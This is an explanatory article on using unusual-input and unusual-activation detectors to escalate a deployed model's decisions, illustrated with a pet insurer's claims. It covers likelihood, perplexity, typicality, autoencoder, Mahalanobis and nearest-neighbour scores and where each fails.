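# Unusual Inputs or Unusual Activations: Which Should Trigger Escalation of a Deployed Model's Decisions?

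## What does it mean to escalate a decision because something looks unusual?

Companies now let machine-learning models make decisions that staff used to make, such as whether to approve a loan, remove a comment or pay an insurance claim. Having a person check every decision would undo the labour savings, so many systems instead include a monitor, a component that scores each decision and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The system then escalates the decision, which means handing it to a human reviewer, a stronger model or a safe fallback instead of acting on the model's output. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) traces this idea to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970 on classifiers that may decline to answer.

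Some monitors escalate a model's decision when something looks unusual. A monitor can compare the input with earlier inputs, or it can compare the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes in its internal layers while processing an input, with activations recorded earlier. The two methods often give different results for the same case, so whoever builds the system has to choose which one should trigger escalation.

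### One claim, from upload to payment

In insurance, AI systems already handle some claims and escalate others to people. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes software that extracts the text of uploaded invoices and AI models that check fields such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy. Cases on which the system is uncertain go to human experts. In the company's German pet insurance, 49.7% of claims in 2025 went through with no person involved. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes an Australian system for food spoiled in power cuts, in which seven AI agents check details such as coverage, weather and signs of fraud in under five minutes, and then a person makes every payout decision. Only the German system therefore needs a rule for choosing which claims a person sees.

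Suppose a customer of a simplified German-style pet insurer uploads a vet's invoice for €180 for a dog's ear infection. The invoice and the policy record are the input to a language model. The model processes this input layer by layer, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every word fragment in the text. The model then outputs either "pay €180" or "refer". Referrals go to a claims handler anyway, so the monitor only matters when the output is "pay". It computes a score for how unusual the input or the activations are. The insurer pays if the score is below a threshold and holds the payment if it is above.

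*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as interrupting a decision, sending it to someone or something with more authority, and resuming only when an answer comes back. For the pet insurer, that authority could be a handler or a larger model that rereads the invoice. A safe fallback could be an automatic request for a clearer scan.

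*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the escalation threshold from two costs, *c_w* for acting on a wrong decision and *c_l* for a review. If the model's decision has probability *p* of being right, acting costs (1 − *p*)·*c_w* on average, while escalating always costs *c_l*. Escalating is therefore cheaper when *p* is below 1 − *c_l*/*c_w*. If a review costs €10 and a wrong payment costs €200, a handler should review every claim that the model has less than a 95% chance of deciding correctly.

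Nobody knows *p*, and the model's own estimate of its accuracy is a poor substitute. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred such estimates for eight language models from how readily each one escalated, using recorded human decisions in areas such as loan approval and content moderation. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97% across models, while actual accuracy stayed between 75% and 80%. A signal that does not depend on the model's self-assessment could therefore help, and novelty is one candidate. But a novelty score is not a probability of error, so the cost formula applies to it only after somebody has measured how often high-scoring claims turn out to be wrong.

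### Where each detector attaches, and what access it needs

An input detector sits in front of the model and measures input-space novelty, which is how much an input differs from the reference data, judged from the input itself. The detector can be very simple. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for a system that finds runways in camera images. They computed each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flagged the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The pet insurer could do the same with invoice length, language, currency and amount.

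An input detector can also be elaborate. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) passes each prompt through three separate text encoders and compares the result with about 40,000 harmless prompts. The encoders are neural networks with their own activations, but they are not the monitored model. Replacing the claims model would leave every score unchanged, so this is still an input detector.

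An activation detector sits inside the monitored model and can score a claim only after the model has at least partly processed it. It measures representation-space novelty, which is how much the model's activations on this input differ from the reference activations. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms of the reject option. A "separated" rejector shares nothing with the predictor, so it works with any predictor and can make it unnecessary to run the predictor on rejected cases, but it has no information about where that particular predictor goes wrong. A "dependent" rejector has this information because it is built around one model.

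Access to the model often determines which kind of detector a deployer can use, regardless of which is more accurate. If the insurer rents its model through a provider's interface, it has black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as being able to query a model and observe its outputs, without its weights or activations. Some interfaces also return the probability of the output, which *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) calls gray-box access, but they still don't provide activations. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), which presents a detector of fabricated answers built on internal states, rules out direct use on closed interfaces for this reason. The insurer can therefore run an input detector by itself, but would need the provider's cooperation to run an activation detector.

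An insurer that hosts its own model can read the model's activations, but it also has to maintain any monitor built on them, because activations are specific to one version of one model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes, which are small classifiers fitted to activations with labelled examples, on two open models, froze them, and then updated the models. Compressing the weights to save memory caused a large drop in the probes' accuracy in at most 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples, caused a large drop in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. In a targeted test, realigning the new activations with the old ones, with no new labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed repair.

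Tsatsos (2026) reports a milder effect in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Probes for harmful requests, trained on four base models, kept nearly all their accuracy on two successors of each, even though the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) presents a way to build probes that tolerate updates better than standard ones.

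All three results concern probes, and there is reason to expect novelty detectors to do worse. A linear probe reads activations along one direction, so movement at right angles to it leaves the score unchanged, whereas a detector that measures distance in every direction registers that movement. In Tsatsos's experiments, distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) shifted activations on the same prompts to a cosine similarity of between 0.79 and 0.96 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. A distance-based detector fitted on the old model could then score an ordinary vet's invoice as unusual. Refitting the detector after every update is the prudent default, and it requires only running the reference claims through the new model, without labels.

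### Unusual compared with what?

Both detectors need reference data. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as those data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. For a small image classifier, the reference is the training set. Large language models go through several rounds of training on different data, and *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) points out that an input can be OOD for one round but not another, and that outsiders often cannot observe the first and largest round. An invoice for a parrot is not new to a model that has read much of the internet, but it may be the first in the insurer's files. For escalation, the practical reference is the insurer's own settled claims, such as last year's.

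Even then the boundary is vague. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test photographs step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. These figures don't show at which step the photographs became OOD.

It matters a good deal what has changed. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, published in 2021,

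 divides the features of a text into semantic features, which correlate with the correct label, and background features, which do not. A background shift (also called covariate shift) changes style, domain or conditions and leaves the correct answer as it was. If a chain of clinics adopts a new invoice template, the dog's ear infection is still covered. A semantic shift changes what the task is about, for instance when customers start sending in bills for pet-sitting and the model has never learned such a category. The flight-booking assistant that receives a request for meal vouchers, an example in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, is in the same position. Real shifts tend to mix the two.

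Both detectors also miss concept shift, in which the correct labels change but the distribution of inputs does not (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*). Suppose the insurer stops covering dental cleaning on 1 January and nobody updates the model or the policy text it reads. The invoices for cleaning look the same as in December and the model processes them the same way, but the payments are now wrong.

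### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose the model approves 10,000 payments in a month, 100 of them wrongly. The monitor flags 60 of the wrong approvals and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones. Its recall, the share of wrong approvals it flags, is 60%. Its false-positive rate, the share of correct approvals it flags, is 5%. Because correct approvals are so much more common, 495 of the 555 payments sent to the handlers, or 89%, are false alarms.

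Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so researchers often fix one and report the other. Ganguly and colleagues, for example, report the false-positive rate at 95% recall, which is the fraction of safe prompts the monitor flags when it is set to catch 95% of harmful ones.

AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. Suppose two wrong payments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong payment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one correct payment, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

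A detector's AUROC depends on which cases count as positive. In most OOD research the positives are unusual inputs, but the insurer wants to detect wrong payments. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 for foreign invoices may be close to useless for finding mistakes.

### Three questions that get confused

Escalation is meant to determine whether a model's decision is wrong, but an input detector gives evidence about whether the input is unusual, and an activation detector gives evidence about whether the model is processing it unusually.

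A model can handle an unusual input correctly and still make a mistake on an ordinary one. A handwritten invoice from a village vet in Portugal is unlike nearly everything in the insurer's files, but the model may read it correctly, in which case escalating it wastes a handler's time. On a printed invoice from a clinic the insurer deals with daily, the total might include an unpaid balance from an earlier visit. If the model pays that total, it pays again for treatment the insurer has already reimbursed. An input detector is unlikely to flag this invoice, because it looks ordinary. An activation detector might flag it if the misreading changes the activations detectably. But if the model makes this mistake routinely, it will have made it on the reference data too, and the activations will look normal.

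For the third question, Guérin and colleagues use the term "out-of-model-scope". A model's scope is the inputs on which it is correct, so an input is out-of-model-scope when the model is wrong on it, whether or not the input is unusual. Their experiments on image classifiers show that success at detecting OOD inputs can give a false impression of safety.

Aviation regulators also separate the first two questions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) report that the European agency's guidance lists the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation as separate things to monitor. They argue that a camera image can satisfy every operating condition even when the model fails to find the runway features it needs.

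In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that detectors that read a model's internal features measure whether an input leads to features far from those seen in training, not whether the input came from a different distribution. Dario and colleagues accept much of this, since an alarm from internal features doesn't show whether the input was odd or the model misread it. But they propose keeping the methods, no longer calling them out-of-distribution detectors, and judging them by the errors they catch. That seems the better response for escalation, because a claims handler needs to know whether the payment was right, not whether the invoice was statistically odd.

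### Why use novelty at all?

If neither detector can tell us whether a decision is wrong, the natural alternative is to train a classifier on wrong decisions, but labeled examples are hard to get. Customers who receive too much money seldom complain, so many errors are discovered late or never, and next year's failures have not happened yet. Attackers make this worse because, as Ganguly and colleagues describe, an attacker needs only one pattern that is missing from the defender's list, while the defender has to keep extending the list.

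Normal data, by contrast, are plentiful. An insurer launching a model has years of settled claims but hardly any examples of that model's mistakes. It can fit a detector to the settled claims alone. Hodge and colleagues describe this as drawing a boundary around the in-distribution data when nobody can anticipate what will fall outside it. This may be the only kind of detector available at launch.

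The insurer does collect labels afterwards, because each payment a handler overturns is an example of a failure. With enough of these examples, it can train a probe. But they come only from claims that the monitor flagged. To learn about mistakes on claims that looked normal, the insurer also has to send handlers a random sample of unflagged claims.

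## How do detectors of unusual inputs work, and where do they fail?

To detect unusual claims, the insurer needs a score for how much each new claim differs from its settled ones. Hand-picked measures, like the brightness and edge counts of the runway images, only work if somebody knows in advance what to measure. The usual alternative is to train a second model on the reference data and score each new input by how badly it fits that model. The second model can be a generative model, a language model or an autoencoder.

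### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and can produce new examples from it. Many generative models can also compute a density *p*(*x*) for any input *x*, which estimates how concentrated the data are around *x*. The insurer would train one on last year's claims, adjusting its parameters to maximize the total log-likelihood, the sum of log *p*(*x*) over those claims. It would then compute a score, −log *p*(*x*), for claims held out of training, set the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed, and escalate new claims that score above it.

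Different models arrive at the density in different ways. PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, predicts each pixel of an image from the pixels before it and multiplies the probabilities. Glow, a normalising flow, passes the image through a chain of reversible steps, *f*, which training shapes so that ordinary images come out as Gaussian noise. Its log-likelihood is

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*_noise(*f*(*x*)) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

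The first term measures how plausible the output is as noise. The second corrects for how much *f* stretches or squeezes the space around *x*.

### Perplexity under a language model

A language model predicts each token of a text (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Perplexity measures how surprising the actual tokens were. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*(token *i* | earlier tokens) )

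If the model gives the four tokens of "The dog has fleas" probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.16, the natural logarithms are −1.61, −2.30, −0.69 and −1.83. They average −1.61, so the perplexity is e^1.61, or 5. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens. If the sentence ends in "otitis" instead, and the model gives that word a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises to 10.

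Perplexity is another form of likelihood, since its logarithm is −log *p*(*x*) divided by the text's length, *N*. The division keeps long texts from scoring as unusual merely because they are long. The score also depends on the language model's training data. A general-purpose model measures how unusual an invoice is relative to internet text, so the insurer would have to train it further on claims to measure how unusual the invoice is relative to other claims.

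### Reconstruction error of an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. Training minimises the difference between the input and the rebuilt copy on reference data. The code is too short to hold everything, so the network has to rely on regularities in the reference data. An input that breaks those regularities should come back distorted, and the size of the distortion is the novelty score.

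Suppose a certain tablet costs €2 on all the insurer's past invoices. A linear autoencoder can compress two fields, the number of tablets and the total price, into a single number and rebuild both perfectly. Now an invoice arrives for 10 tablets at a total of €45. The closest pair the autoencoder can produce is 20 tablets at €40, so the error is √(10² + 5²), or about 11. But an invoice for 1,000 tablets at €2,000 has an error of zero, because the price is still €2 per tablet. A blank invoice, for no tablets at €0, also has an error of zero. A likelihood detector would probably flag the 1,000 tablets, which lie far from the usual amounts. Blank inputs are harder for both detectors to catch, as experiments with images have shown.

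### The house-number result

Likelihood detectors rely on unfamiliar inputs getting low likelihoods. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it SVHN, which contains house numbers from Google Street View. The house numbers got higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

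They measured this in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ *p*(*x*) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower value means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flags low likelihoods would flag the photographs and accept the house numbers.

The effect also appeared in PixelCNN and in variational autoencoders, which estimate likelihood differently. It was present throughout training, and averaging five separately trained Glow models barely changed it. A model trained on clothing pictures (FashionMNIST) assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits (MNIST) than to new clothing pictures, at 1.833 bits per dimension against 2.958, where lower means more likely. The effect did not hold in reverse, however, and a Glow model trained on house numbers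 gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods, as it should. Images of a single flat colour received the highest likelihoods of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by low-level statistics. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around that average. If we approximate log *p*(*x*) by a quadratic around the shared mean *x*₀, the average log-likelihood of the new data minus that of the training data is about

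½ Tr[ ∇² log *p*(*x*₀) · (Σ_new − Σ_train) ]

where ∇² log *p* is the curvature of the log-density and the Σs are the covariances of the two datasets. Near a peak the curvature is negative. The variances for the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, so the difference in variance is negative too, and the product is positive. For a simplified version of Glow, the sign comes out this way whatever values the parameters take. The explanation also makes a prediction, which held: fading images towards grey, which shrinks their variance, raised their likelihood.

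Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) found in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* that SVHN's official training and test sets don't come from the same distribution. On a standard measure of distance between image sets, two random parts of the training set are 3.3 apart, while the training and test sets are 16.7 apart. The test images, which the 2018 experiment used, are easier, and this inflates their likelihood. The mismatch may have widened the gap, but it can't have created the whole effect, since the effect also appears with clothing and digits.

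### Why the most likely input may never occur

Suppose an invoice has 100 independent fields, and each takes its most common value 75% of the time. The most probable invoice has the most common value in every field, but its probability is 0.75^100, or about 3 in 10 trillion, so the insurer will never see it. Real invoices have the most common value in about 75 fields and less common values in the other 25. Each such invoice is less probable than the most probable one, but there are vastly more of them.

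The same thing happens with a standard Gaussian in many dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, but the squared distance of a random draw from the centre averages *d* in *d* dimensions, with a standard deviation of √(2*d*). Nearly all draws therefore lie in a thin shell of radius about √*d*, called the typical set. With 3,072 dimensions, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the radius is about 55. The density at the centre is e^1536 times the density in the shell, yet the squared distance of a draw near the centre would be about 39 standard deviations below average. A detector that flags only low density would rate an input at the centre as the most normal possible.

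Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, conclude that the house-number result is not a paradox. They give a one-dimensional example in which the reference data follow a Gaussian with variance 1 and the new data follow a Gaussian with the same mean and a tiny variance. The new data get a higher average likelihood, even under a perfect model of the reference data.

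Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame the models instead. They argue that a photograph of a house number should have zero density under the true distribution of animal and vehicle photographs, because even infinitely many draws would not be expected to produce one. A small modeling error can still make such foreign images look more probable than ordinary ones. In their example, there are a million equally likely ordinary images and 10,000 foreign ones. If a model wrongly moves 1% of its probability to the foreign images, spread evenly, each becomes more probable than any ordinary image. The average negative log-likelihood of ordinary images rises only from about 13.82 to 13.83, which a developer would hardly notice.

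This dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. Both accounts suggest a similar remedy for the insurer, which is to treat suspiciously high likelihoods as a warning too. The problem may also be smaller for claims than for pictures. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) reports that the paradox seldom appears in tabular data. Density and typicality can differ much less in a claim record with ten columns than in an image with 3,072 values. Scanned invoices and long free text are the riskier inputs.

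### Typicality tests

A typicality test flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, compute the average of −log *p*(*x*) over the training data, call it *H*, and score new data by

| −log *p*(*x*) − *H* |

The test averages −log *p*(*x*) over a batch of inputs and flags the batch if the average differs from the model's entropy, *H*, by more than a threshold. Repeatedly resampling held-out reference data sets that threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test, using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten.

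Testing claims in batches is of limited use for escalation, because if ten claims together look odd, the insurer still doesn't know which payment to hold. The method in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) has the same limitation. It uses a generative model that also yields likelihoods for subsets of the variables, and compares the batch averages of all these likelihoods with the values the model implies. It beat typicality tests on tabular data and handwritten digits, and it can point to the variables that changed. An insurer could use it to notice that a chain of clinics has changed its invoices.

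In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a flow on each of three image collections, CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA (photographs of celebrities), and measured how well several scores picked out single images from the other two. The figures are AUROCs, with unusual images as the positives. The second-to-last column is a correction for image complexity, and the last is their own method, SITN.

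| Trained on | Unusual images | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

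Testing for typicality fixes the well-known failure of likelihood-based detection, but it does worse than chance at finding faces among CIFAR-10 photographs. The faces' likelihoods fall in the middle of the photographs' range and vary less, so the faces look more typical than the photographs, and no one-sided or two-sided threshold on likelihood can fix that.

Typicality is also somewhat arbitrary because it depends on what we measure. Li and colleagues point out that the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian looks atypical if we measure distance from the centre, but typical if we measure the average of the coordinates, which is close to zero for ordinary draws as well.

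### Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections

Another repair is to ask whether an input is likelier under the reference data than under something else. The insurer would train one model on its claims and a second, the background model, on documents in general, and then compute

log *p*_claims(*x*) − log *p*_background(*x*)

A low ratio means that the input looks more like a general document than like a claim. A nearly blank page gets a high likelihood from both models, so the effect of its simplicity cancels out. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that this test would be the best possible if the background model matched the unusual inputs exactly. Zhang and Wischik therefore argue that the ratio is the principled method rather than an ad hoc fix. But the insurer doesn't know what its unusual inputs will look like, so it has to guess at a suitable background. Researchers have tried randomly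 altered copies of the reference data and large general image collections.

A file compressor can also serve as the background. The complexity correction subtracts the image's compressed size in bits, for instance as a PNG file, from −log₂ *p*(*x*). Simple images compress well, so the correction subtracts less from their scores and they look less normal.

The table shows that the correction lifts the AUROC for house numbers among photographs from 0.105 to 0.782 but makes detection much worse on models of faces. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the same correction on ten pairs of image collections with another type of flow and got quite different figures. For house numbers under a model of faces, they report 0.80, while Bomatter and colleagues report 0.077. The result depends so much on the implementation that anyone deploying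 the correction should first test it on their own data.

Likelihood ratios, which are meant to fix plain likelihood, were just as uneven in Kim and Yoon's tests. They scored 0.85 at detecting house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs. But they can also make a working detector fail. With a model trained on handwritten digits, they scored 0.09 at detecting pictures of clothing, where plain likelihood had scored 0.98.

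### What the 2026 methods add

SITN relies on a flow that turns ordinary images into Gaussian noise. A CIFAR-10 image becomes 3,072 numbers, which should look like independent draws from a bell curve if the image is ordinary. A single image is therefore a large enough sample for a statistical test. SITN checks whether the numbers have the right distribution and whether they are correlated with one another. It converts each result into a percentile among held-out ordinary images and keeps the more extreme one. Because the percentiles come from ordinary images alone, the operator can set the false-positive rate without any examples of unusual ones.

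Bomatter and colleagues also damaged CIFAR-10 photographs in 19 ways, such as blur, snow and heavy compression. SITN's AUROC averaged 0.85 across them, against 0.59 for likelihood and 0.69 for typicality. It was weakest on changes of contrast, at 0.60. SITN also gives some ordinary photographs very high scores, because the flow often fails to turn large plain backgrounds into proper noise. Invoices that are mostly white paper might cause the same problem, though the tests covered only small images.

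Kim and Yoon start from an identity for the average log-likelihoods of reference data *P* and unusual data *Q* under a model *M*:

E_P[log *M*] − E_Q[log *M*] = KL(*Q*‖*M*) − KL(*P*‖*M*) + H(*Q*) − H(*P*)

The KL terms measure how far each distribution is from the model, and H is entropy, a measure of how varied and unpredictable the data are. Even if the model fits *P* perfectly, the left side can turn negative when *P* has much more entropy than *Q*, as when *P* is photographs and *Q* is images of house numbers. The paper's method, SPEM, therefore raises the entropy of suspicious inputs. It uses features from a separate image classifier to compare each image with stored reference images. It then adds random noise to the image, with more noise for less similar images, and computes the likelihood of the noisy version.

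The AUROC for house numbers among photographs rises from 0.026 to 0.992, but the similarity score alone, with no generative model, reaches 0.995. Feeding the flow noise scaled by similarity, without the image, gives 0.994. The classifier's features therefore account for nearly all of the performance on these benchmarks. The flow did help when Kim and Yoon replaced the similarity scores with artificially weak ones, raising AUROC from about 0.76 to between 0.78 and 0.82. Still, an insurer with a good encoder would do well to try plain similarity to past claims first, which is close to what Ganguly and colleagues do with text prompts.

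### A better model of the data can be a worse detector

One might hope that these troubles will fade as generative models improve. Li and colleagues argue that they won't, because *p*(*x*) is the wrong quantity. What a detector needs is the probability that an input is OOD, and by Bayes' rule

*p*(OOD | *x*) ∝ *p*(*x* | OOD) / *p*(*x*)

A generative model of the reference data supplies only the ratio's denominator, *p*(*x*). Without the numerator, we can't in general infer anything about the ratio from *p*(*x*). Expressing the data in different coordinates can also change *p*(*x*), but it doesn't change the ratio.

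In one example, reference data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and out-of-distribution (OOD) data follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The detector models the reference data as a bell curve with mean μ and flags inputs with low likelihood. The best model of the data has μ = 0, but it gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be OOD. Moving μ far to the left makes the model describe the data very poorly, but inputs farther to the right then get lower likelihoods, which is the correct order for this task. The AUROC is about 0.86 for the correct model and 0.92 for the shifted one.

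Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained models. They fitted RealNVP flows of various sizes to CelebA and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows that modelled faces worst were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, flows with better likelihoods on faces had lower AUROCs. Zhang and colleagues had already seen this in a cleaner test, in which they treated one trained Glow model as the true distribution and briefly trained a second on its samples. The second model was necessarily a worse description of that distribution, yet it detected CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.96 for the first.

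A more powerful generator did not make the approach reliable. Li and colleagues used a diffusion transformer, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. It had been trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and they scored images by its training loss, which is roughly how badly it removes the noise. This score worked reasonably well for spotting photographs of plants and animals from another collection, iNaturalist, but failed catastrophically on close-ups of textures. When they added noise to the texture images, the model often restored them accurately even though it had never trained on them. This is a problem for reconstruction error as well, because a network that has learned to rebuild images in general will also rebuild unfamiliar ones, and its error will then be a poor measure of novelty.

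The bell-curve example is a little unfair, since the absurd model wins only because the OOD data lie on one side. It would have done very badly if they had been at −2. But this is also why the objection matters, because any score depends on an implicit assumption about where the unusual inputs will be. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score there are some alternative distributions on which it does no better than guessing. An insurer therefore can't expect a detector to catch everything unusual. It has to specify which unusual claims would harm it, collect or invent examples, and test the detector on those.

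### Typos, foreign languages and repeated lines

For text, perplexity has the same bias towards simple inputs. Suppose the vet types "The dog has flaes", and the misspelling is a single token with probability 0.00001. The perplexity of the sentence jumps from 5 to 56, although any reader knows what the vet meant. Program code and foreign languages also get high perplexities from a model trained on little of them. Even in an ordinary invoice, each digit of a random invoice number has a probability of about 0.1, so a short invoice full of reference numbers can have a higher perplexity than a long, conversational one.

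Repetition, by contrast, lowers perplexity. If a 20-token line with a perplexity of 50 is printed ten times, a good language model might give each token after the first copy a probability of 0.95. The perplexity of the whole text would then drop to about 1.5. An invoice that bills the same consultation ten times would therefore have a lower perplexity than one that bills it once, and a detector that only flags high perplexity would miss it.

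A two-sided threshold would catch the repeated consultation but would also raise some alarms on harmless boilerplate. Dividing by the likelihood under a general language model would help with the typo and the invoice number, because both models predict these equally poorly. It would not help with the invoice from Portugal, because a general model predicts Portuguese text far better than a model trained on German claims does. The ratio would still flag the invoice as unusual, even if the insurer's claims model can process it without difficulty.

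## How do detectors of unusual activations work, and where do they fail?

An activation detector might avoid the false alarm on the Portuguese invoice. If the claims model has learned that "otite" and "Ohrenentzündung" both mean an ear infection, the two words may lead to similar activations in its later layers. A detector that reads those layers would then give the invoice an ordinary score. This depends partly on how the detector measures distance, but mostly on what the model has learned to represent.

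### Turning a claim into a point

The insurer first has to choose which layer's activations to check. Activations in early layers stay close to the wording of the invoice, while those in late layers have more to do with the decision. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared layers of image classifiers and found that earlier ones often separated unusual images better than the final one did. Its final method used a weighted sum of the scores from all the layers. A logistic regression on validation examples set the weights, so a useless layer would get almost no weight.

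A layer produces many lists of numbers for each input, one for every position in an image or every token in a text, and the insurer has to reduce them to one score. Lee and colleagues, working with image networks, averaged over positions. Averaging over a 500-token invoice would shrink the effect of one strange token to 1/500. The insurer could instead read only the last token, whose activations can draw on the whole invoice but may hold little beyond what the model needs to predict the next word. It could also score every token and keep the highest score, but longer invoices would then cause more false alarms because they have more tokens that can score high by chance.

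After pooling, each claim is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. The insurer runs last year's settled claims through the model, records their points, and sets a threshold as it would for an input detector. It still has to define the score.

### Three distances

Let *z* be the pooled activations of a new claim. The reference claims fall into classes *c*, here "pay" and "refer", and each class has a mean μ_c. The matrix Σ is the covariance of the reference points around their own class means. The (squared) Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

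D(*z*) = min_c (*z* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where the reference claims vary little.

Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the claims at once, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀:

R(*z*) = D(*z*) − (*z* − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (*z* − μ₀)

The subtraction is meant to cancel deviations that have nothing to do with the difference between the classes.

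Nearest-neighbour distance does without means and covariances. It is the distance from *z* to the *k*-th closest reference point:

K(*z*) = ‖*z* − *z*_(k)‖

This method makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but the insurer has to store every reference point and search through them for each new claim. Many versions first scale all the points to length 1, which discards information about how strong the activations are.

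Suppose there are only two activations and eight settled claims. The four paid claims lie at (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (4, 0.5) and (4, −0.5). The four referred claims lie at (−2, 0.5), (−2, −0.5), (−4, 0.5) and (−4, −0.5). The class means are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and within each class the variance is 1 for the first activation and 0.25 for the second. Two new claims arrive, A at (0, 0) and B at (3, 1.5).

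| Score | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance to the nearest class mean | 3 | 1.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance, squared | 9 | 9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 9 | −0.9 |
| Nearest neighbour, *k* = 1 | 2.06 | 1.41 |
| Nearest neighbour, *k* = 3 | 2.06 | 2.24 |

B is half as far from its class mean as A, but it deviates in a direction with half as much spread, so their Mahalanobis distances are equal. Relative Mahalanobis distance also uses the variances over all eight claims, which are 10 and 0.25. A is at the overall mean, so its score doesn't change. B's score falls by 9/10 + 2.25/0.25 = 9.9, which makes B look more normal than some of the settled claims.

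Which ranking is better depends on what the second activation represents. Ignoring B, as relative Mahalanobis distance does, is correct if the activation tracks the language of the invoice, but a serious mistake if it tracks signs of a forged letterhead. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't resolve this either, because its ranking of the two claims changes with *k*.

The covariance matrix is harder to estimate and invert for real activations. With 4,096 of them, it has about 8.4 million separate entries, and with fewer than 4,096 reference claims it has no inverse. The insurer would have to reduce the number of dimensions first or add a small constant to the variances.

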